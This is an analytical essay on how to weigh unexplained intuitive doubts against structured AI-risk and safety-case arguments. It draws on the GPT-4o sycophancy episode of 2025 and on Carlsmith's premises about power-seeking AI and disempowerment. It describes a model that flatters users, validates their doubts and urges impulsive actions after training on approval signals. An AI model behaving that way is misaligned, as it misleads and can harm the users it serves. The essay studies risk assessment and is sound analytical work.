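# Weighing Intuitive Dissent Against Structured Arguments About AI Risk and Safety

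## How an intuition and a structured argument can conflict

A structured argument sets out explicit premises, inferences and evidence that lead to a stated conclusion, with or without probabilities. A company may use one to argue that its AI system is safe enough to release, and a researcher may use one to argue that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Intuitive dissent occurs when an informed person follows either kind of argument to its end and judges the conclusion wrong, but cannot yet say which premise or step fails. Such dissent is hard for a decision-maker to weigh because nobody can inspect an intuition the way they can inspect an argument.

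### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A conflict of this kind arose at OpenAI in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks that the company ran on the update. Offline evaluations score a model on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations look mostly for direct harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage patterns with those of people on the old one. Experienced staff also spend long stretches talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

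The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update because of those impressions alone, despite the good results, and decided to launch. It released the update on April 24 and 25.

Complaints came right away. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest advice. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI described more serious behavior, writing that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed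 the model's standing instructions to reduce the behavior. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, and it later called the launch "the wrong call".

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. People often approve of answers that flatter them, so a model trained partly on approval was likely to do well in an A/B test that also measured approval, which helps explain why the numbers looked good. The offline evaluations did not reveal the problem because none of those OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy.

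Accounts differ on how much the testers had worked out. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Its reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the updated model too readily prolonged conversations and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a company messaging channel to discuss sycophancy.

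The two versions may be partly compatible. OpenAI concedes that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and discussing a problem with colleagues is different from formally flagging it in a launch review. But the versions describe different failures. In OpenAI's version, the testers had a correct impression that they could not explain, which is almost purely intuitive dissent. In the reporters' version, they had identified the problem and lacked only a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. The employees' account is more specific, and OpenAI had some interest in describing the warning as faint, but the employees were speaking months after everyone knew what had gone wrong.

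OpenAI changed its launch rules in response. It promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability, hallucination (confident false statements) and personality problems, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It also committed to stopping launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Other promised changes were to give hands-on testing more weight, add an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models before release, and include sycophancy evaluations in the deployment process.

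OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI later added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety testing, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. So the company now measures something its testers could at most describe before. Its promise to stop a launch on qualitative signals alone is harder to assess, because good scores do not test it.

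### Safety cases, credence and defeaters

The reasoning for the launch can easily be laid out as an argument, though OpenAI's published account does not present it formally. The conclusion was that the update behaved well enough to release, and the evidence was the evaluation scores and the preferences of users in the A/B test. Getting from that evidence to the conclusion required an assumption that hardly anyone would have thought to write down, which was that one of those measurements would have revealed any serious fault in the update's behavior.

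If that inference were written down with its evidence attached, the reasoning would be a rudimentary safety case. A safety case, which engineers also call an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the traditional form, in which reasoning steps rest on evidence and assumptions and together support a top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example whose top claim is that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two narrower claims supporting it are that the system would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional cyberattacks and that it creates no risk of novel ones.

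Few people who read such a case will be certain of its conclusion. Their credence is their degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A launch manager might have a credence of 0.95 that an update is fit for release, while an uneasy tester has a credence of 0.7. Both think the update is probably fine, but the difference could matter a great deal to the decision. High credence in a whole argument is also hard to justify, because small doubts about its parts add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of them necessary, and found that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each, since seven factors of 0.993 multiply to about 0.95. They caution that this holds for independent components, and that a claim with several separate lines of support might warrant more confidence.

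Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events happen. Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecaster to explain confidence. Suppose the sun fails to appear on one in twenty of the days when the forecaster predicts it. The forecaster is well calibrated if they claim 95% confidence in those predictions, but not if they claim certainty. Although a credence applies to a single claim, calibration can be judged only over many, so one launch that went wrong cannot establish whether OpenAI's testers, or its managers, were well calibrated.

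A person who can say what is wrong with an argument has a defeater, which is a reason to withdraw belief in a claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack, and the reasoning for the GPT-4o launch can illustrate them all:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. A transcript in which the updated model applauds an obviously reckless decision would rebut the claim that it behaves well.
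- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. If a software fault had recorded some thumbs-down ratings as thumbs-up, nobody could have relied on the A/B figures.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The users really did prefer the update, but people can prefer a model because it flatters them, so their preference does not establish that it behaves well.

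The undercutting defeater was the one available before the launch. The A/B data did not support the conclusion OpenAI drew from them, though nobody has suggested the data were wrong.

Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* distinguishes attacks on an argument's conclusion, on a premise and on an inference. Writers use the labels for these attacks differently, so it helps to check which sense is intended. For example, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous style of safety case, uses "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak to justify the confidence a claim requires.

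### Two directions of conflict

The GPT-4o testers were uneasy about a conclusion that something was safe, but people can also intuitively doubt a conclusion that something is dangerous. Someone might argue that companies will build AI systems that surpass people at most intellectual work, that some of these systems will pursue aims their makers never intended, that people will fail to correct them in time, and that a catastrophe is therefore likely. A listener may be unable to reject any of the premises and still find the conclusion absurd.

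Both are cases of intuitive dissent, but the testers had spent hours with the model they were judging, while nobody has used the systems in the catastrophe argument. A feeling that the argument is absurd may still be based on something real, such as familiarity with past predictions of doom that failed, or a sense that a chain of plausible steps is weaker than it sounds. (If an argument needs seven independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is about 48%.) The feeling may also be only a reaction to a strange or unwelcome conclusion, and it can be hard for the person who has it to tell the difference.

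They also differ in how soon anyone learns the answer. Users settled the question about the GPT-4o update within three days. A person who dismisses a forecast of catastrophe may wait decades, and a year without a catastrophe is little evidence for either view if the forecast was about a later date. That person therefore gets few chances to learn whether their sense of what is absurd is reliable.

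"Absurd" is also a much stronger verdict than "slightly off". A tester who feels uneasy is only denying that the case for release is good enough, whereas someone who calls a catastrophe absurd is claiming that its probability is close to zero. Even a good reason to think that an argument overstates a danger often gives little support to that claim.

The two kinds of dissent also favor opposite actions, since doubt about a safety case favors caution and doubt about a catastrophe argument favors carrying on. This makes it tempting to treat them inconsistently. A cautious reviewer will be inclined to respect the uneasy tester and dismiss the person who finds talk of catastrophe absurd, and a reviewer who is eager to build will do the reverse. Whether a feeling is evidence cannot depend on which policy it supports. The harm from being wrong does differ between the two directions, sometimes enormously,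 but that difference should affect decisions about what to do rather than beliefs about the risk.

### When dissent is evidence of a flaw

Much of the safety-case literature would give an unexplained feeling no standing. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, which are challenges to a safety case. It cites work on Assurance 2.0 for the view that nobody can meaningfully evaluate or rebut a challenge that lacks an explicit rationale and premises. In its example of a proper defeater, a critic disputes the claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, objecting that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. An engineer can check that objection by measuring the wind, but has nothing to measure if the critic says only that "it felt slightly off".

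As a rule for what goes into the written record of objections, this is sensible, and it keeps out frivolous challenges. As a rule about evidence it is too strict. A reviewer who cannot rebut a feeling can still ask how often feelings like it, from people like this, accompany real faults. That suggests a test that does not require the dissenter to explain anything:

*A dissent is evidence of a flaw in an argument only if it is more likely to occur when the argument is flawed than when it is sound.*

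Dissent is evidence of a flaw only if P(dissent | flawed) is greater than P(dissent | sound). The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which determines how far the dissent should move a reviewer's credence. A tester who finds every update slightly off has a likelihood ratio of one, so that tester's unease is not evidence of a flaw, even when the update is bad.

The test depends on the dissenter's position as much as on their skill. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside "red-teamers" examine safety cases explicitly to find flaws. This is a good way to collect defeaters and counters the biases of the team that wrote the case. But people whose job is to oppose will oppose sound and unsound cases alike, so we learn little from their opposition beyond the specific flaws they find. Misgivings from someone who helped build the system and wants it released are more informative,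 because that person has reasons to keep quiet when nothing is wrong.

The GPT-4o testers' unease could plausibly have come from the model's sycophancy. They knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave and talked with this one at length, and long conversations can reveal sycophancy, which the evaluations left out. But a harmless change of tone can also make a familiar model feel off, and some of the testers complained about tone. To judge how much their unease was worth, one would need their verdicts on other releases. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch but publishes no record of what the testers thought of each. The version it restored in April, first released in late March, was also too sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report and as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Neither account mentions whether the testers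 had objected to that version. If they hadn't, they were less sensitive to sycophancy than the April episode suggests.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on this case is that it became famous because the doubters were right. If they had objected to a harmless update, OpenAI would have had no reason to publish an explanation, and nobody would now count the objection as a false alarm. The episode shows that good measurements and justified unease can coexist, but not how often they do.

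A dissent can be evidence of a flaw in an argument even if the dissenter is wrong. It might raise the probability of a flaw from 2% to 6%, which leaves the argument very likely sound. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The reasoning for the April launch did not rule out sycophancy, and it would have had that gap even if the update had been harmless.

The third question is what to do, and the answer depends on the consequences of each choice as well as the probabilities. If a week's delay would do little harm and releasing the update could do serious harm, a small chance that the testers are right may justify waiting, even for a manager who thinks they are probably wrong. OpenAI framed its decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the testers' impressions could change the decision only if they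 outweighed all the favorable data. They might have justified a few more days of testing without meeting that standard. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a rival company, had developed one in 2022.

A reviewer who faces such a conflict can start by mapping the argument, so that everyone can see which step the dissent might concern. The reviewer can then try to turn the doubt into an objection that someone can check. If part of the doubt can't be stated that way, the reviewer can ask how reliable the dissenter's judgment is on questions of this kind, and look for a track record. The next step is to calculate how far the dissent should move the probability that the argument is flawed. Finally, the reviewer can decide what to do and record any remaining doubt, with the reasons for accepting it.

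## Mapping the argument to find the disputed step

An argument map is a diagram showing which claims support or oppose which others. Someone who cannot say why a conclusion is wrong may still be able to say which premise they believe least.

### Drawing the map

Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* describes the conventions of a University of Melbourne critical-thinking course built around such maps. The conclusion goes in a box at the top, with reasons and objections below it, each of which can have reasons and objections of its own. A reason usually contains several claims that support the conclusion only when combined. For example, "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only with the further claim that all humans are mortal, so both claims go under a single arrow. A separate arrow marks an independent reason, which would still support the conclusion if the other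 reason failed. The most common mistake among Twardy's students was confusing claims that belong to one reason with independent reasons.

The distinction determines how much a single doubt weakens the argument. When four premises share an arrow, a doubt about any of them weakens the whole reason, but when they are four independent reasons, the conclusion may easily hold without one of them.

Most arguments also leave some premises unstated. The person drawing the map adds these in square brackets to show that they weren't in the original. Twardy's students found them using two rules devised by Neil Thomason. Under the Rabbit Rule, every meaningful term in the conclusion must also appear in each reason, since nobody can conclude something about rabbits from premises that never mention rabbits. Under the Holding Hands rule, every meaningful term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion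 or in another premise of the same reason.

For example, in the reasoning for the GPT-4o launch, the conclusion was "The update behaves well enough to release", and one reason was "Users in the A/B test preferred the update". The phrase "behaves well enough to release" doesn't appear in the reason, so the argument breaks the Rabbit Rule. The obvious fix is to add the premise "[An update that users prefer behaves well enough to release]". Written out, that premise looks doubtful, and an uneasy tester could have rated the premise low without having worked out that the model was sycophantic.

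Passing both rules does not make an argument good, and Twardy treats them as rules of thumb. He also noticed that bright students kept breaking the Rabbit Rule in their own maps, probably because they filled in the missing premise in their heads. Such gaps were very easy to see in someone else's map. That is a good reason to have a second person check the map, and the dissenter is an obvious candidate.

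Once the argument is mapped, it is best to ask the dissenter for a credence in the conclusion before anyone does any arithmetic. The dissenter then rates how likely each premise is, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and finally how likely the conclusion would be if every premise held. Multiplying these ratings gives the credence that the dissenter's views imply for this line of argument. If one rating is far below the author's, that is probably the disputed step. If the ratings all resemble the author's but the credence stated at the start does not, either the ratings do not express what the dissenter really thinks or the dissent concerns something missing from the map.

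### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The method is easiest to see on an argument that already has numbers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, set out six premises for the view that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. This is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, engineering or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and whose plans take realistic account of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

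The premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
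4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment (40%): some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The running product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Premises 3 and 5 reduce it by the largest proportion, about 60% each. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, but thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which is far short of ending human control.

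Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. When he put in low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 5% figure is also strictly a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for that.

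In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but raising premise 5 alone from 40% to 80% would bring the product to 10.3%. He had told one reviewer that he was thinking of revising that premise, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it might also be able to go much further.

### What a different conclusion implies about the premises

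Suppose a listener finds 5% absurd and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%. The six premises together entail the catastrophe, so the listener cannot consistently give their combination more than 0.1%, about 1/51 of Carlsmith's figure. The listener must therefore give at least one premise a lower probability than Carlsmith does. The whole reduction could fall on one premise, or it could be spread across all six by multiplying each probability by 0.52.

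| Premise | Carlsmith | 0.1%, if only this premise changes | 0.1%, if all six change | 50%, if all six change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 1.3% | 34% | 91% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 1.6% | 41% | 96% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.8% | 21% | 79% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 1.3% | 34% | 91% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.8% | 21% | 79% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 1.8% | 49% | 99% |

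A listener who makes the whole reduction at premise 5 has to believe that, even after AI systems have sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, the chance that humans completely lose control is below 1%. Someone might well believe that, but it is a strong claim, and others can now ask the listener to defend it.

Spreading the doubt across all the premises looks much more modest. Halving every probability treats the premises unequally, since it takes premise 6 from near certainty to about even odds. Cutting the odds on each premise by the same factor is more even. A cut of about fourfold gives 33%, 51%, 15%, 33%, 15% and 83%, which also multiply to about 0.1%. None of these numbers is extreme, so a person can think Carlsmith's final estimate is fifty times too high without holding any single belief that would surprise him. But they need a reason to be more skeptical at every step,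 and a reason that general may be a doubt about the whole argument.

If six probabilities multiply to 0.1%, at least one must be below 32%, because 0.32 to the sixth power is slightly more than 0.001. A listener who accepts that each premise is at least as likely as not, given the earlier ones, must therefore give all six together a probability of at least 1.6%. But plenty of people who "can't fault" an argument would rate some of its steps well under 32% if asked, because being unable to refute a premise is different from thinking it probable.

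A dissenter who puts the risk at 50%, and so thinks Carlsmith far too optimistic, cannot trace the disagreement to a single premise. Making premise 3 certain raises the product only to 13%. Making premise 1 certain, as someone impressed by recent AI progress might want to, raises it to 8%. Making any three premises certain raises it to at most 49.4%, so the dissenter has to raise at least four. The last column of the table shows one way to reach 50%, which multiplies the odds on every premise by a little under six. If the full 50% comes from this argument, each premise must also be at least 50% likely, so the dissenter has to reject Carlsmith's 40% for both premise 3 and premise 5.

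A dissenter who thinks the risk is higher than the argument concludes can instead say that much of the danger lies outside the six premises. The map then needs more branches to cover the other routes to catastrophe. A dissenter who thinks the risk is lower can't explain the disagreement this way, because extra routes can only add to the risk.

### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked various people to review the paper and rate its premises. Twelve allowed it to publish their reviews, and their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Open Philanthropy later funded the company Good Judgment to ask its "superforecasters", people with strong records in shorter-term forecasting, to rate the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their median answers.

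The table compares Carlsmith with the superforecasters and four of the reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI; Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance; David Thorstad, a philosopher; and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. The "Product" column is simple multiplication, and "Stated" is the overall probability each gave.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
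| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reach almost the same overall estimate, but for different reasons. Aschenbrenner agrees exactly with Carlsmith on premises 2, 3 and 4. He differs partly because he expects people to be able to correct misbehaving systems, and partly because he thinks the values of uncorrected ones would probably be only subtly wrong. Garfinkel disagrees most sharply with premise 3, because he finds it plausible that developers can easily select against power-seeking in practice. An experiment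 showing that alignment is very hard should therefore change Garfinkel's estimate a good deal and Aschenbrenner's much less.

The superforecasters' total of 1% hides a more surprising pattern. They were more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, and their estimates for those premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. Their skepticism begins at premise 4 and is strongest at premise 5, where their estimate is an eighth of his. They gave premise 6 only 40%, but Carlsmith considers that premise substantially a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill may not help much.

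Even a good map of an argument may not isolate the step a person doubts. Garfinkel and Thorstad both questioned instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power is useful for most goals. Carlsmith defends this idea at length but does not give it its own premise, so a reader who rejects it has to decide whether to assign a lower probability to premise 3, premise 4 or both. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides almost the same argument differently, with one claim that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones and another that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. A person who accepts the first claim and rejects the second can identify the disputed step immediately. If a dissenter hesitates over which premise to reject, the map may divide the argument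 in the wrong place.

### Whether long chains push estimates too low

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was well above the product of the probabilities he gave his premises, and he was one of several critics who distrusted the multiplication. Their objection is called the "multiple-stage fallacy", and *Multiple stage fallacy* explains it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which makes at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

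The page lists three mistakes that tend to occur together. People estimate the probability of a later stage from today's perspective instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so adding enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, concludes there that people should avoid the method altogether.

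The first mistake can be very large when the stages share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true in a careless world and a 30% chance in a careful one. Judged separately, each premise has a 60% chance of being true, and multiplying the six probabilities gives less than 5%. The correct answer is about 27%, because nearly all of the probability comes from the careless world, where the premises tend to be true together. Someone who had seen the first five come true would be almost sure that the world is careless and should give the sixth about 90%. Multiplication gives the right answer if the person raises the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier premises being true, but that is hard to do when those events are only imagined.

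In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between them, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the format.

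Carlsmith anticipated some of this. All his probabilities after the first are conditional, and an appendix to the paper restates the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to be consistent. Soares's numbers may be more informative. He put the three-premise version at 77%, and when he quickly rated all six premises he got about 69%. The longer chain therefore lowered his estimate by only about eight points, much less than the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares took a gap that wide as a sign of real disagreement about AI.

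The proportional gap is larger for the superforecasters, whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, while they gave the conclusion 1%. Some of that gap could come from using medians, because the median forecast for a conclusion need not equal the product of the median forecasts for its premises. Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether the product of their own probabilities differed from the probability they would have given directly. Anyone using a map can ask a dissenter the same question.

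Other replies defend the method itself. Yudkowsky had used one of Jeff Kaufman's estimates as a bad example, and Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He agreed that people find it hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened, but thought that breaking a large uncertain question into steps still helps more than it hurts. He noted that businesses routinely use this method to predict how many customers will complete a purchase, and that it works much better than guessing the total. This example favors the method, though, because a business can measure each step on thousands of customers and nobody can do that for Carlsmith's premises.

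Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really are conjunctive, meaning that several separate things all have to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a tiny probability, and breaking it into parts shows why. Doing this well means dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one underlying factor, such as how competently governments respond, drives several premises, that factor should become a premise itself.

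As another check, Soares suggested drawing the opposite argument as a chain too. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Moderate ratings of 50%, 75% and 60% then give humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether survival requires all three, since people might survive with only two. But drawing a second map helps expose that kind of question, and a dissenter whose ratings produce both a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival has to revise the ratings or one of the maps.

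The format can also bias estimates upward when an argument lists alternative routes to an outcome, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If someone names ten independent routes to disaster and a reader gives each 5% out of politeness, the combined probability is about 40%, although the reader may have found none of them credible. A long list of alternative routes therefore deserves as much suspicion as a long list of steps that must all occur.

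### What experiments on argument mapping have measured

Nearly all the experimental evidence on argument mapping comes from university courses. Researchers usually measure improvement by effect size, which is the average gain in test scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely students' scores vary). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Philosophers at Monash University, where Twardy worked, had compared their own teaching with the Melbourne mapping course and found that theirs did much worse. Twardy suspected that the enthusiasm of the course's founder, Tim van Gelder, explained much of the result. To find out, he took over as lecturer, despite having little teaching experience. About 135 first-year students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the semester. They gained 0.72 standard deviations, roughly 90%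 of what van Gelder's own classes had gained. Van Gelder's enthusiasm was evidently not the whole explanation, although he still taught two of the nine discussion groups. There was no control group, so Twardy compared the gain with published estimates of about 0.34 standard deviations for an ordinary first year at university.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) contains the largest body of results. It pools 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses, including work by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart. The average effect size was about 0.7, compared with about 0.11 for a semester at college and 0.34 for critical-thinking teaching in general in other reviews. Van Gelder described the analysis as work in progress, many of the studies were unpublished, and he had developed the method being tested. He also wrote that nobody had run a large trial that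 randomly assigned students to learn with maps.

The gains depended heavily on practice. In the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors, the effect averaged 0.85. Van Gelder can therefore explain weaker results by saying that a course that shows students some maps but leaves out the intensive practice has not really tried the method. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the method harder to refute and limits what a busy reviewer can expect from drawing a first map.

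Lighter versions have had more modest or less certain results. A 2009 study at Monash, which used mapping exercises with computer feedback in weekly classes of 30 to 40 minutes, found a gain of 0.45, according to *The effectiveness of a single intervention of computer-aided argument mapping* (Carrington, Chen and colleagues, 2011). Carrington and colleagues themselves gave accounting and marketing students a single expert-led session, followed by practice in ordinary classes. Most of the 223 students who returned a questionnaire thought mapping helped them think critically, but the marketing students did not find that it helped them write essays. The 25 students who took a skills test both before and after improved, but this is weak evidence because they were a small group of volunteers with no comparison group.

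*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared students in a 12-week seminar with a control group. The seminar students mapped passages from contemporary philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than the control students' scores. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, and those who choose a demanding course on argument may be readier to improve. Still, this is better evidence than a gain measured without a control group, and the test did not involve drawing maps.

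The research has since spread across many fields. In *Charting the field*, a scoping review, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) survey what researchers have studied and where the gaps are, but do not estimate a combined effect. They hope the review will guide future work, especially on experimental validation, which suggests that the field still needs more such validation.

These studies mostly measured how well students reason after weeks of training. None of them tested whether people given a map of an expert argument about a serious risk were more likely to find a known flaw in it than people without one. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, because finding a missing premise takes much the same skill in a philosophy paper as in a safety case. But a flaw in a safety case may depend on technical facts that practice with arguments would not supply. The support for mapping AI risk arguments therefore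 comes mainly from examples where a map visibly helps, as when it distinguished Aschenbrenner's position from Garfinkel's.

### What a map can miss

Sometimes the consideration behind an intuition does not appear on the map. Carlsmith's overall picture, for example, felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he had a background sense that visions of the future of this type usually turn out wrong. This intuitive dissent from his own argument does not belong to any of the six premises. He tried to allow for it, "hazily" as he put it, in the probabilities he gave.

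Lowering confidence in every premise because of a general doubt can count that doubt several times. Someone who lowers the probability of each of six premises by a tenth cuts the probability of the conclusion almost in half. It is cleaner to rate the premises without the general doubt, then record it as a separate objection to the whole argument and apply it once. Other people can then see how large the adjustment is and argue about it.

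A neat argument map can also look complete when it isn't. A careful map of the case for launching the GPT-4o update would have accurately included good evaluation scores and satisfied users but left out flattery. One remedy is to add a bracketed premise such as "[No other fault would make the update unfit to release]" and have everyone rate it. People usually find it hard to rate that premise highly, and the dissenter may rate it lowest. Carlsmith acknowledges that his map has gaps too. One reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention given to the possibility that people would voluntarily hand power to AI systems.

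Asking for ratings also carries a risk, because people who are required to give a number will give one even if they have no real estimate. A dissenter who knows that 0.8% on premise 5 would justify their conclusion may choose that number and come to believe they had always thought it. It helps to collect the ratings before doing the arithmetic, and to repeat the exercise a few days later with the argument divided differently, for example into Carlsmith's three premises. If the doubt falls on the same step both times, the dissenter has probably found the step they dispute. If it moves, the reviewer should record it beside the map as a doubt about the whole argument, rather than assign it to the premise with the lowest rating.

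## Turning a vague doubt into an objection that can be checked

A dissenter who has found the step they distrust may be able to say only "I think there is something wrong here". Bloomfield and colleagues give that sentence as an example of a doubt that someone may enter in a safety case, and their method, Assurance 2.0, has rules for handling it from there. A safety case can accept a doubt this vague and still meet the demand for an explicit rationale, which Gohar and colleagues draw from work on the same method, if the doubt has to become precise before anyone can settle it.

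### From doubt to defeater

An Assurance 2.0 case is a kind of argument map with evidence at the bottom. Every reasoning step has a written justification. Many steps also depend on a side-claim, such as the claim that a list of hazards is complete.

The reviewer adds the doubt as a new node and points it at whatever they distrust, which can be a claim, a reasoning step, a piece of evidence or another doubt. Clarissa/ASCE, the software for the method, then marks the affected claim as "unsupported", a third verdict alongside true and false, which means that nobody has yet established the claim. A higher claim normally counts as true only when everything directly beneath it does, so the verdict spreads upward to the top claim. The case is now "open", and nobody should treat it as finished. Claims on other branches keep their status, so everyone can see how much of the argument the doubt affects.

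Bloomfield and colleagues use "doubt" for a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Someone then has to investigate it, and may dismiss it as unwarranted. Otherwise they sharpen it into a more specific objection, for example that the justification for a step is inadequate, and build a small argument beneath it to show whether the objection is right.

If the investigators sustain the defeater by showing it is true, the developers must change the argument and possibly the system. If they refute it, the original argument stands, and the defeater can stay in the file as a comment for later readers with the same worry. The developers can also accept a defeater as a residual risk and explain in writing why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. The software then treats the defeater as false, so the top claim can count as true again, and only the written explanation shows that the defeater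 was accepted rather than refuted.

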